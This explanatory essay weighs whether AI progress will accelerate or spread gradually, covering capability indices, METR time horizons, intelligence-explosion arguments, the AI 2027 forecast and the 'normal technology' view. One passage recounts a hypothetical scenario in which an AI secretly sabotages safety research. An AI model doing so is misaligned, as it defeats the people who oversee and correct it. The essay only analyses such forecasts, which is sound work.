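# Will AI and robotics advance faster or more cautiously as they take on human intellectual work?

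## What the question asks and how pace is measured

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now write software, prove mathematical theorems and carry out parts of scientific research. Until recently, only humans could do such work. People disagree about whether AI and the robots it controls will advance faster or more cautiously as they take on more human intellectual work.

Some expect progress to accelerate because AI will do more and more of the work of building better AI. Others expect a gradual advance like that of electricity or the computer, in which the technology keeps improving but firms and institutions take decades to reorganise around it. A third group wants to deliberately slow the improvement of AI without stopping it, a policy known as pacing, so that safety research and law have time to catch up.

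### Three paces and two kinds of caution

People disagree about the pace of AI and robotics partly because they are talking about different things. Some mean how fast frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, are improving. Others mean progress in robots, which need good models but also hands, motors, sensors and experience of the physical world. Still others mean diffusion, the spread of either technology through firms, households and countries.

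These paces can differ. A company can give a million customers a better AI model overnight, but giving them robots means manufacturing a million machines. Use can also lag behind capability. When Anthropic's AI model Claude Mythos Preview set a record on a test of long tasks, *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*, from the newsletter Faster, Please!, predicted that the record alone would not persuade American companies to let AI work unsupervised.

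Use can also grow faster than capability. The podcaster Rob Wiblin, in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, reported that the combined revenue of Anthropic and OpenAI had grown at an annualised 700% over the six months to July 2026. Yet the broad index of capability that he trusts most had climbed at a roughly steady rate since late 2024. His explanation is that errors at each step became rare enough that handing a well-specified job to an AI agent (a system that works through many steps by itself) took less time than attempting it oneself. Arithmetic makes this plausible. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time will finish a hundred-step task without an error in 37% of attempts, and at 99.9% it will do so in 90%. A sudden jump in revenue is therefore good evidence of growth in use but rather weak evidence that capability has sped up.

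"Cautious" also has two meanings. Progress may be slow because the work is hard or adoption is difficult. For example, a hospital may want an AI system to manage its records, but they are stored in six incompatible formats. Progress may also be slow because people who could go faster choose restraint. In 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a voluntary worldwide slowdown among frontier laboratories. OpenAI supported the call and the head of the chipmaker Nvidia opposed it, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

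Slow progress would look the same on a chart whether it came from technical difficulty or from restraint, but the two causes end in different ways. Engineers reduce difficulty gradually, and no government can abolish it by decree. Restraint can end suddenly if one competitor abandons it. In a borderline case, a firm might keep an agent away from its accounts because the agent makes mistakes. The firm is making a choice, but the underlying problem is still difficulty, since the product isn't yet good enough for the job. Restraint in the stricter sense means holding back something that would work and that somebody would pay for.

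### Steady, exponential and faster than exponential

Suppose the longest task an AI system can manage today would take a skilled person one hour. Linear growth adds the same amount to that length in every period, while exponential growth multiplies it by the same factor. Growth is faster than exponential when the doubling time shrinks. In the last column of this table, the first doubling takes seven months, and each later doubling takes 20% less time than the one before.

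| Months from now | Steady: one hour more every 7 months | Exponential: doubles every 7 months | Faster than exponential: doubling time shrinks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 hour | 1 hour | 1 hour |
| 7 | 2 hours | 2 hours | 2 hours |
| 14 | 3 hours | 4 hours | 4.9 hours |
| 21 | 4 hours | 8 hours | 17 hours |
| 28 | 5 hours | 16 hours | 148 hours |
| 35 | 6 hours | 32 hours | no finite value |

The final entry is correct because the successive doubling times of 7 months, 5.6 months, 4.48 months and so on add up to 7/(1 − 0.8) = 35 months, so infinitely many doublings would fit into less than three years. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fits eight curves to AI progress, including one that behaves this way, the hyperbola $y = a + b/(t_0 - t)$, which grows without limit as time $t$ approaches the date $t_0$. Nothing real becomes infinite, so such a trend has to break before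 that date, but it can still describe the years before the break.

People who expect the doubling time to shrink usually point to a feedback loop. In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Rodriguez describes a version in which a company hands much of its coding and experiments to its AI. The next model therefore arrives sooner and does even more of the work, so the one after that arrives sooner still. "RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, which then do the same. It is "full" when no human takes part.

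Whether a record shows acceleration depends on the scale. The exponential column gains one hour in its first seven months and sixteen in its last seven, so its growth in hours speeds up even though its doubling time stays constant. Epoch AI takes the logarithm of task length, which turns exponential growth into a straight line. On that scale, acceleration means that the doubling time has shortened.

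There may be no correct scale for measuring AI capability. The online essay *General capability* argues that every available measure tracks something related to capability but not identical to it, and that the true quantity could look quite distorted next to the measured one. It compares this to IQ, where the step from 85 to 100 equals the step from 115 to 130 only because the test's designers built the scale that way. This seems right, and it means that any claim that AI progress has sped up is a claim about a particular measure. The problem is less serious if several measures built in different ways show progress speeding up at the same time.

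Exponential growth may also be the beginning of an S-curve, which starts slowly, speeds up, and levels off as it nears a limit. Early data aren't enough to determine that limit. Suppose two S-curves both start at one hour and at first double about every seven months, but one has a ceiling of 1,000 hours and the other 10,000. After 21 months they stand at 7.94 and 7.99 hours, a difference too small for any test of AI to detect. After almost nine years they stand at about 970 and 7,660. METR is a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do on their own. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives this problem as a reason for not fitting S-curves to its own data, because with only the left side of the curve, tiny changes in the measurements produce very different ceilings. The absence of a slowdown so far is therefore compatible with either a nearby limit or a very distant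 one.

Diffusion often follows an S-curve too, and its ceiling is known, since no more than 100% of households can have electricity. Electricity is the standard example of a general-purpose technology, one that people use across the economy and that keeps improving as it spreads. The capability and adoption of such a technology both rise for decades, so a forecaster has to say which one they are forecasting.

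### Complements, substitutes and the slowest step

AI can complement people by making their work more productive or substitute for them by doing the work without them, and a single model can do both in the same office. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the company's agents, working alone, succeeded in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs (the long computations that produce a new model) but only 25% of tasks that involved writing code for the systems that serve finished models to users.

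The distinction matters because people who remain in the loop limit the speed of the whole. Imagine a research project that takes 100 days, of which AI can take over 90, while people need the other ten to decide what to try and to judge the results. If AI does its share ten times as fast, the project takes 9 + 10 = 19 days. At a hundred times as fast it takes 10.9 days, and with infinitely fast AI it still takes ten. In general, if AI handles a fraction $f$ of the work and does it $s$ times as fast, the project as a whole goes faster by a factor of

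$$\frac{1}{(1-f) + f/s}.$$

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. The ten human days are a bottleneck, a step that does not speed up and so limits how fast the whole process can go. Making the AI faster soon stops helping. Cutting the human share from ten days to one raises the maximum speedup from tenfold to a hundredfold. Cutting it to zero removes that limit, though something else, such as the supply of chips, may then become the bottleneck.

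The formula assumes that the division of labour stays fixed, which it probably won't. Researchers with cheap AI labour may run fifty rough experiments where they once planned one carefully, which shrinks the human step. That step can also grow, because someone has to read all the results. *How AI Has Progressed Over 70 Years* (Franco, Davoudmanesh and colleagues, 2026) concludes that people have kept contributing as systems learned more, but in different places, mostly ones that nobody records.

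At the frontier, AI still seems mainly to complement human work. The Indian Express reports that when METR investigated Anthropic in autumn 2026, it found that human researchers were in control and that much of the speed-up in their work came from using AI as a research assistant. METR also saw some signs that AI's fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more.

### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

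Researchers usually test AI models on benchmarks, which are fixed, scored sets of questions or tasks. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI development, observes that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, meaning that the best models get nearly everything right and the test no longer distinguishes between them. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks so that models from different years can be compared on one scale.

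The method comes from school examinations. If two pupils sit different papers, their marks are not comparable, but if enough other pupils have sat both papers, their results show which paper was harder and by how much. Epoch AI's *Methodology* applies this to a large table of models and benchmarks. Each model has a capability $C$. Each benchmark has a difficulty $D$ and a slope $\alpha$, which describes how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. The expected score is

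$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha (C - D)}},$$

so a model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. A statistical procedure then finds the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that together fit all the known scores best. Nobody sets the difficulties by hand. Release dates and computing power play no part in the calculation either, which is reassuring, because it means that the procedure does not build any upward trend into the index.

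How much one ECI point changes a score depends on the benchmark. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, and ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, have the same difficulty of 145.4 but different slopes. A model that rises from 140 to 150 on the ECI should go from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI. Near the middle of the range, one point adds about two percentage points on WeirdML and about five on ARC-AGI.

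Epoch AI set an arbitrary scale by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in June 2024, and 150 to GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. The scale has no maximum, and in theory a ten-point gain is equally impressive anywhere on it. Epoch AI estimates that the frontier has recently advanced by 14 points a year.

The index has the same faults as the benchmarks it combines. Developers can tune a model to do well on well-known benchmarks, and they choose which results to publish, though Epoch AI runs its own tests to offset this. A specialised model may score low despite excelling in its speciality. A steeper line on the index still means that something has changed, and the paper behind the method, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), proposes using it to detect the rapid acceleration that some people expect from automated AI research.

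### How the time horizon works

METR measures tasks in units that a layman can picture. As Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains, METR grades every task by how long a human expert needs for it, which puts a ten-second task and an eight-hour one on the same scale.

METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of the tasks in its collection and averages the times of those who succeed. For some tasks it relies on estimates. It has an AI agent try each task six times. The agent nearly always does well on short tasks and badly on long ones, so METR fits a falling curve that predicts the chance of success from the human completion time. The model's time horizon is the human completion time at which the curve crosses 50%.

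One doubling means that this crossing point has moved to tasks twice as long, so the step from 30 seconds to a minute counts as much as the step from eight hours to sixteen. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, puts the crossing point at about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. That is between ten and eleven doublings.

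A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take humans two hours. People often misread it as the time the agent works, but agents usually finish much faster. An agent with a two-hour horizon also isn't necessarily dependable on two-hour tasks. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success, but *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) gives its horizon at 80% success as only 25 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Repeated attempts help only with the tasks that had mixed results.

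METR measures the length of a task by how long it takes professionals who are as new to it as a new hire would be. Wiblin thinks it plausible that someone who knew the software intimately would in some cases need only a tenth of the time, which would shorten the horizon by the same factor. This matters a good deal for predicting when AI could replace an experienced employee, but less for the trend, because dividing every horizon by ten would not change the doubling time.

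A harder objection is that the tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a computer can score them automatically. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, points out that they involve no other people or agents and seldom carry a penalty for mistakes, and he concludes that the graph is almost no help in predicting whether AI will replace knowledge workers. That goes too far, because much paid programming consists of well-specified tasks with checkable results. But if AI improves more slowly at messy work than at well-specified work, the doubling time for one is a poor guide to the other.

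The measure has also been running out of hard tasks. For Claude Opus 4.6 the margin of error ran from 5 to 66 hours, as Lee notes, because the model solved some of the hardest problems in the collection, leaving little to show where it would fail. By May 2026 METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented METR's updated evaluation. It adds far longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one test of judgment, models had to design new evaluations of AI, and METR's staff considered none of the results useful.

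## The case that progress will accelerate

The classic argument for acceleration comes from I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses every person at every intellectual activity. He reasoned in four steps:

1. People can build such a machine.
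2. Designing machines is itself an intellectual activity.
3. The machine can therefore design better machines than people can.
4. Those machines can design better ones still, which causes an "intelligence explosion" and leaves human intelligence far behind.

A machine that beats every engineer at everything can design better machines than they can. For this to lead to an explosion, Good also has to assume that improvements don't become harder to find faster than the designers become better at finding them. Without that assumption, progress could level off. Suppose the first machine designs one that is 50% better, which designs one that is 25% better, and each later gain is half the one before. Every machine is better than its designer, but none ever reaches two and a half times the level of the first. Much of the modern dispute about acceleration is about this assumption.

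Good thought someone would probably build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century, but nobody did. He was closer about the design, expecting "vast artificial neural circuitry", which fairly describes today's frontier models. Good (1962) had already imagined central machines that would design simple robots and do most of the robots' thinking, while medicine and other urgent fields made "giant strides every month".

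The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, called the explosion the Singularity, a point beyond which our existing models of the world stop working. He expected it to be fast, by analogy with evolution. Natural selection tests a design by letting animals live or die with it, while people can imagine the outcome and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. Vinge argued that a machine running such simulations much faster than a brain would outpace people by a similar margin.

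Vinge based his dates on the steady improvement of computer hardware and wrote that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He also wrote that if his prediction failed, hardware trends would flatten in the early 2000s because engineers could not automate the design of ever more complex chips. Computing power per dollar kept rising instead.

Vinge doubted that speed alone would be enough. He asked whether a dog's mind, running very fast for the equivalent of a thousand years, would ever reach a human insight. If not, a million fast copies of a mediocre researcher might stay stuck on a problem that one great researcher could solve.

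He also thought that nobody could prevent the Singularity. He argued that each advance in automation brings such large economic and military advantages that a country which banned it would merely let someone else get there first. This is a claim about human behaviour, and it could be false even if Good's technical reasoning is sound.

### Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

The inventor Ray Kurzweil described the feedback as a law of history in his book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) and his essay *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001). The essay treats life, brains, tools and computers as a single evolutionary process. Each stage produces more capable methods, which build the next stage, so every stage takes less time than the last. The first steps of life took billions of years, humanlike species developed over millions, and *Homo sapiens* over hundreds of thousands. Brains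 then made tools, which can improve without genetic change. Sharp edges, fire and the wheel took tens of thousands of years. By the year 1000 a fundamental change of method took a century or two, and by 2001, in Kurzweil's view, only a few years.

Kurzweil estimated that the overall rate of technical progress doubles every decade. If that doubling time stayed constant, the twenty-first century would contain nearly 15,000 years of progress at the pace of the year 2000. Kurzweil's figure is about 20,000 because he thought the doubling was getting faster.

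His strongest data are about computers. He plotted 49 twentieth-century calculators and computers by how many calculations per second $1,000 would buy, adjusted for inflation. That number doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by the time he wrote. Because the doubling time shrank, the growth rate itself was rising.

The machines on the chart use five technologies: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, covers only the last of them. Kurzweil accepts that each technology follows an S-curve. He argues that when one nears its limit, engineers switch to another that is just beginning its steep climb, so the S-curves join into one continuing rise. He expected Moore's law to end by 2019 and three-dimensional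 circuits to take over.

The essay also contains a small mathematical model, which supports less than the law claims. Let $V$ be the computing power that a fixed sum buys and $W$ the world's knowledge of how to build computers. Power is proportional to knowledge, so $V = c_1 W$. Computers add to knowledge in proportion to their power, so $dW/dt = c_2 V$. Together these give

$$\frac{dW}{dt} = c_1 c_2 W, \qquad W = W_0\, e^{c_1 c_2 t},$$

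which is ordinary exponential growth with a constant doubling time. In this model, computers that help to design computers produce fast progress but no acceleration. Kurzweil gets acceleration by adding a separate assumption, that spending on computing also grows exponentially. If spending levels off, the doubling time stops shrinking.

### Milestones and levelling curves

Kurzweil later supported his law with a chart of great events from the big bang to the internet, which get closer together toward the present. The physicist Theodore Modis collected the data for this chart, and in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (2012) he points out that they are poor. He had combined fifteen timelines by different people, but only twelve were independent. One had no dates, so he supplied them. Another consisted of his own guesses, and some entries came from an assignment that a biology professor had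 posted online for a class.

A bigger problem is that people know more about recent events than ancient ones, which alone would make milestones bunch up near the present. Someone told Modis that he should have listed Facebook beside the internet, and he wondered whether anybody would remember either in a thousand years. This bias seems a decisive objection to the chart, but it does not apply to the series of 49 computers, where Kurzweil measured something definite.

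Modis also tested an exponential curve fitted to the milestones. It predicted new ones in about 2009, 2015 and 2018, and one every six days by 2022. *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* reports that none of the first three appeared. A supporter of Kurzweil might count the neural networks behind modern AI as a milestone, and the method has no rule for deciding whether they qualify. But no reasonable list could include a world-changing event every six days. Modis's alternative, an S-curve, puts the next milestone around 2033 and the one after that in 2078.

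He thinks all natural growth eventually levels off. He infers from American oil production, transistor counts and world population that a trend has already covered 7 to 13% of its range by the time it seriously affects society, so it can grow at most 14-fold from there. AI has exceeded this limit, at least as METR measures it. By February 2026 the best time horizon was more than a thousand times as long as that of the original ChatGPT, which was already a worldwide sensation.

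Kurzweil answers the general objection by arguing that a new method replaces each exhausted one. Modis replies that a chain of S-curves can itself level off. Chemists discovered the stable elements in four bursts over three centuries, and Italy built its railways in three waves, but both series ended. However, the number of stable elements and the size of Italy set obvious limits on these examples. Kurzweil thinks the physical limits of computation are more than a century away. Even if he is right, researchers may not find the next method on time, and four successful replacements are little evidence for a law.

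Ceilings are hard to predict too. Modis thought internet use had reached its ceiling at 72% of Americans and would pause at 33% of people outside the United States and the European Union. Internet use has since passed both figures.

The historian Henry Adams extrapolated history in this way before Kurzweil did. In 1904, according to *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025), Adams derived a "Law of Acceleration" from the growth of coal extraction. He later predicted that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025.

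### AI research as a feedback loop

People in AI now make a version of the argument that doesn't depend on a law of history. AI research is largely intellectual work. Someone has an idea, writes the code, runs an experiment and interprets the result. Once a model can do this work, its owner can run many copies on the chips that trained it, and each copy can work faster than a person. If the copies produce a better model, it is also better at AI research.

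Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made this case in *The Adolescence of Technology* in January 2026. He describes "powerful AI" as smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and able to work alone for weeks. The computers that trained it could run millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. A million copies at 10 times human speed would do ten million years of human thinking every year, although slow equipment or experiments might delay them. The model would have no body, but it could operate existing robots and help design new ones.

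Amodei argues that if the exponential trend of the past decade continues, AI will be better than people at essentially everything within a few years, even without acceleration. He adds that progress will probably be faster than this trend, because AI writes much of Anthropic's code and already speeds up work on the next model. He thinks that in one or two years, one generation of AI might build the next by itself.

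He says AI may not advance nearly that fast. Part of his evidence is what he has seen inside his own company. He can see more there than outsiders can, but he also has a product to sell.

*AI 2027*, a scenario that the forecasting group AI Futures Project published in April 2025, describes the loop in much more detail. In the scenario, a fictional company automates coding in March 2027 and has superintelligence by December. Robots that build more robots follow in 2028. Scott Alexander, a co-author, advised readers in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* to think of it as an "80th percentile fast scenario", faster than most of the team expected.

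Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025), in *Takeoff Forecast*, explain the reasoning behind the story's most dramatic year. They divide the climb into stages and ask two questions about each one. How long would human researchers need if they had no help from AI and no additional chips? And how much faster would AI make the work? These are their central estimates:

| Milestone reached | Speed-up of software research | Time people alone would need for the next milestone | Forecast time with AI |
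|---|---|---|---|
| AI codes better than the best human coder | 5 times | 4 years | about 4 months |
| AI does research better than the best human AI researcher | 25 times | 19 years | about 4 months |
| AI is vastly better than any human AI researcher | 250 times | 95 years | about 2 months |
| AI is vastly better than people at every intellectual task | 2,000 times | | |

Four years of work at five times the speed would take almost ten months. The forecast is shorter mainly because the speed-up rises from 5 towards 25. Kokotajlo and Lifland count only improvements in software, since a company can use a better algorithm almost at once but has to wait for factories to make better chips.

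They allow for bottlenecks, estimating that a superhuman coder would make coding about a hundred times faster but research only five times faster, because experiments would still take time and people would still have to choose them. Much of the fivefold gain would come from using chips less wastefully. With code available almost instantly, a company could move all its chips to its most promising project, run smaller experiments and catch bugs before they ruin a result.

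The larger speed-ups depend on what the authors call research taste, the ability to choose good experiments and interpret them well. Better taste lets a company learn more from the same chips. The authors asked eight friends who work or have worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind how much faster research would go if everyone were as good as the company's best researcher instead of its median one. The median answer was 6.25 times. They also assume that AI could eventually choose experiments at least a thousand times better than people do.

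That relies heavily on only eight answers. The estimate of a 25-fold speed-up also involved guesswork. One method gave 417, which the authors thought too high, and they settled on 25 after two survey-based methods gave 26 and 24. They acknowledge that the forecast relies on intuition, and their 80% range for superintelligence runs from June 2027 to beyond 2100.

### What would have to be true

For the loop to accelerate, AI researchers must improve faster than research becomes harder. Lifland gives this condition for his team's newer model in episode *50* of the AI safety podcast AXRP (2026). The model borrows from earlier work by Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought. In effect, each doubling of all the research done so far must make AI researchers more than twice as productive.

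Each doubling takes twice as much work as the one before, so progress accelerates only if productivity more than doubles each time. If productivity exactly doubles, the doublings take equally long and progress is exponential. If it triples, each doubling takes a third less time than the last. If it rises by only half, each takes a third longer. Kokotajlo and Lifland report that Davidson's best guess in 2022 was that productivity would quadruple, which would be more than enough for progress to accelerate.

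*AI 2027* initially neglected this condition when forecasting the years before coding is fully automated, assuming that AI which doubles the speed of research also doubles the rate of progress. Lifland now calls this a mistake, pointing out that even AI that speeds up research a million times would achieve very little if algorithms were already close to the best possible. The estimates in the table avoid the error because they compare people and AI working on the same problem. Partly because of the correction, AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) predicts full automation of coding three to five years later than the original forecast.

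AI must also acquire research taste. In Lifland's model, unlimited coding labour with today's taste speeds up research by only about 15 times, because the company still has a limited number of chips for experiments. Taste may be difficult to train because a computer can't check whether an idea was worth pursuing the way it can check whether code runs. The AI models' poor results in METR's test of judgment suggest that their taste still lags well behind their coding.

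Skill at AI research would then have to carry over to everything else. Kokotajlo and Lifland are least certain about this step. They give an 80% chance that people working without AI help would need between 2.4 years and a million years to get from a vastly superhuman AI researcher to superintelligence in every field. Robots would also have to be manufactured. AI research could therefore accelerate sharply inside data centres for some time before factories or hospitals changed at the same pace.

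Finally, the feedback loop will continue only if people allow it. Good called the ultraintelligent machine the last invention humanity would need, but only if it were docile enough to explain how to keep it under control. In AI 2027, a company finds signs that its AI is sabotaging safety research, and a committee of officials and executives votes on whether to keep racing or slow down. The scenario has a separate ending for each choice.

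## The case that AI will advance and spread gradually

The Knight First Amendment Institute published the best-known statement of the gradual view, *AI as Normal Technology*, in April 2025, two weeks after *AI 2027* appeared. In it, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet, which they also count as "normal" technologies. They expect AI to transform the economy, but over decades.

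Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI capability can keep rising quickly while its effects arrive slowly, because benefits and harms come from using a technology, and many steps lie between a better model and its widespread use. When GPT-5 disappointed many people in August 2025, some of them embraced the essay "AI as Normal Technology" as a result. Narayanan and Kapoor replied in their newsletter of the same name that these readers had probably misunderstood the essay, since its argument does not require models to stop improving.

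### Four stages with four speed limits

The current version of these steps comes from *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), a talk Narayanan gave to machine-learning researchers in Seoul and published in AI as Normal Technology. He uses software as his example. The speed limits in the last column come from the talk and the original essay.

| Stage | Example from software | What limits its speed |
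|---|---|---|
| Methods | Language models improve | Chips, cost, and researchers crowding around the same ideas |
| Products | Companies build coding agents around the models | Reliability, and know-how that nobody has written down |
| Early adoption | Programmers find out which ways of using agents work | The time people need to change their habits |
| Adaptation | Firms might write their own software instead of buying it | Reorganising firms, retraining staff, changing laws |

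Even the first stage may be slower than it looks. The number of AI papers doubles in less than two years, but more papers don't necessarily mean more new ideas. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay cites Johan Chu and James Evans, who studied more than a billion citations in 241 subjects and found that new ideas are less likely to catch on in fields that publish more. AI researchers neglected neural networks for decades, and have now built on one design, the transformer, for most of the past decade. Still, Narayanan and Kapoor say that their main argument would hold however quickly methods improved.

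Products develop more slowly because developers need feedback from the real world. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned chess in hours by playing against itself, since losing a simulated game does no harm. Self-driving cars also improved through repeated trials, but this took over two decades because each round of testing had to be safe enough for real roads. Much of what an organisation knows is also unwritten, so developers may have to learn it separately in each industry, or even each firm. And some knowledge comes only from experiments on people, such as drug trials, which societies rightly limit.

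Adaptation is the slowest stage. Factory owners gained little from replacing a steam engine with an electric motor, and they took about 40 years to work out how to rearrange the factory around electric power. Narayanan expects adaptation to AI to take a couple of decades, and thinks it has not really started, even in software.

He divides a software engineer's job into deciding what to build, writing and debugging the code, and delivering a product that someone can take responsibility for. Writing and debugging was perhaps a third of the work before AI. By Amdahl's law, making that third instantaneous would make the whole job only 1.5 times as fast. He adds that the other two parts may be growing, since people have more to specify and check when code is quick to produce. This is a good explanation of why coding agents haven't replaced the engineers at software companies. It is a weaker guide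 to the future, because deciding and checking are also intellectual work, and AI may learn to do them.

### Why dangerous uses move slowest

Narayanan and Kapoor compiled about 50 uses of machine learning to make predictions about individuals, such as who will commit another crime or which child is at risk of abuse. Most of these systems use simple statistical methods that are decades old. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, they give safety as a major reason, because it is harder to anticipate how a complex model will fail.

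One of its examples is a tool that Epic, an American hospital software company, built to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool looked accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, a treatment for sepsis, so in testing it was partly predicting cases that doctors had already spotted.

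AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) objects that this evidence covers only the most careful adopters, while the boldest determine how fast AI spreads. A doctor can type a treatment plan into a chatbot without asking the hospital. The paper cites one study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another in which AI use among legal professionals rose from 19% to 79% in a year.

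In their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor cite an American Medical Association survey that found most doctors used AI, but often for tasks like transcribing dictated notes. Only about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before.

The surveys evidently measured different things, and they are too old to establish how doctors use AI today. The objection is still right that official purchases are a poor measure of diffusion when anyone can use a general-purpose chatbot unofficially. But a doctor who asks a chatbot for a second opinion still makes the decision, and the essay's claim about slow adoption is strongest for systems that would make the decision in the doctor's place.

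### Why high scores may not mean high usefulness

GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, reportedly scored in the top 10% of test-takers on the American bar exam. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay argues that this is very weak evidence that it can practise law, because the exam rewards subject knowledge, which language models retrieve well, and neglects practical skills. Sorting legal requests by area of law is easy to test because it has clear right answers. Preparing a court filing is much harder to benchmark because it involves strategy, on which good lawyers disagree, but automating it would change the profession far more.

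Scores can also hide unreliability. In his AI as Normal Technology talk, Narayanan describes two ways an agent could score 70%. It might succeed every time on 70% of tasks, in which case a company could hand it those tasks. Or it might fail unpredictably 30% of the time on every task, which would make it useless for most unsupervised work.

His team therefore measured reliability separately, including whether agents:

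- give consistent results
- cope with small changes in their surroundings
- can tell whether they have succeeded
- avoid irreversible damage when they fail, such as deleting a company's database

Accuracy rose sharply across models that three leading companies released over about two years, but reliability improved by only five or ten percentage points. Firms might therefore hesitate to automate a job that a model can usually do. Reliability may not stay low, though, particularly now that developers can measure it.

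Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* that benchmarks may understate as well as overstate what AI can do in practice. They propose giving agents long, realistic jobs and studying the results closely. AI as Normal Technology's *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities* describes their first experiment, in which an agent had to develop a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store.

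### The economics of weak links

Economists have a more general reason to expect gradual effects. Many kinds of production are limited by their weakest step. A brilliant drug design, for example, is worth little until someone has tested the drug. Charles Jones of Stanford University has developed this idea in several papers, and he applied it to AI with Philippe Aghion and Benjamin Jones in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017).

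The key quantity is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one kind of work can replace another. If the elasticity is 0.5 and one kind becomes 10% cheaper relative to the other, buyers increase the ratio of the cheaper kind to the other by only about 5%. When the elasticity is below one, the two kinds of work are complements in the sense that output needs both.

Suppose an economy has two equally important groups of tasks. Let $A$ and $B$ be the amounts of work done in each, both starting at 1. With an elasticity of 0.5, output is

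$$Y = \frac{1}{\dfrac{1}{2A} + \dfrac{1}{2B}}.$$

Now let AI take over group A.

| Work in group A | Work in group B | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1 | 1.82 |
| 100 | 1 | 1.98 |
| unlimited | 1 | 2 |
| unlimited | 10 | 20 |
| unlimited | unlimited | unlimited |

Even unlimited work in group A only doubles output. The mathematics is the same as in Amdahl's law, with output in place of speed. In this model, an impressive technology can also end up with a small share of the economy, because its price falls as it does more work. Once group A does ten times as much work, it receives only one-eleventh of all spending, and the rest goes to the tasks that are still scarce.

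The doubling depends on two assumptions. One is that nobody changes jobs. If everyone who worked in group A moves to group B and is equally productive there, $B$ doubles and output reaches 4. The other is the elasticity itself. For an elasticity $\sigma$ below one, with group A unlimited and group B unchanged, output can rise by a factor of at most

$$2^{\sigma/(1-\sigma)}.$$

The ceiling is 2 when the elasticity is 0.5, 16 when it is 0.8 and 512 when it is 0.9. There is no ceiling when the elasticity is 1 or higher. Small differences in assumptions about how far AI's work can substitute for other work therefore lead to very different estimates of growth.

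The last two rows of the table show what happens when AI takes over group B as well. A tenfold increase in group B now raises output tenfold, and if both groups become unlimited, so does output. Real economies would still need energy and materials, but human work would no longer limit output.

The approach to that point need not be gradual either. With an elasticity of 0.5, and if the remaining workers stay in their current tasks, the ceiling on output is one divided by the fraction of tasks that AI has not taken over. Reducing that fraction from 50% to 49% raises the ceiling by only 2%, while reducing it from 2% to 1% doubles the ceiling. The model therefore predicts a long period of modest growth even if automation later becomes complete, so modest growth today is weak evidence against complete automation.

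### What changed in 2026

AI research is the most important place to look for a weak link, because removing one there could start the feedback loop that people who expect acceleration describe. In 2026, Narayanan, Kapoor and their collaborators tested whether agents could do AI research whose success is hard to check.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, used a method they call shadow evaluation. They asked an agent to answer the main questions of two papers that research teams had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but had not yet made public, so the agent could not look up the answers. The original researchers, who had spent months on the same questions, then graded the agent's papers as if reviewing them for the conference.

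The agents ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. Each had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model and access to chips for experiments. They did all the engineering without human help, but made little progress on the questions. The reviewers gave the papers overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

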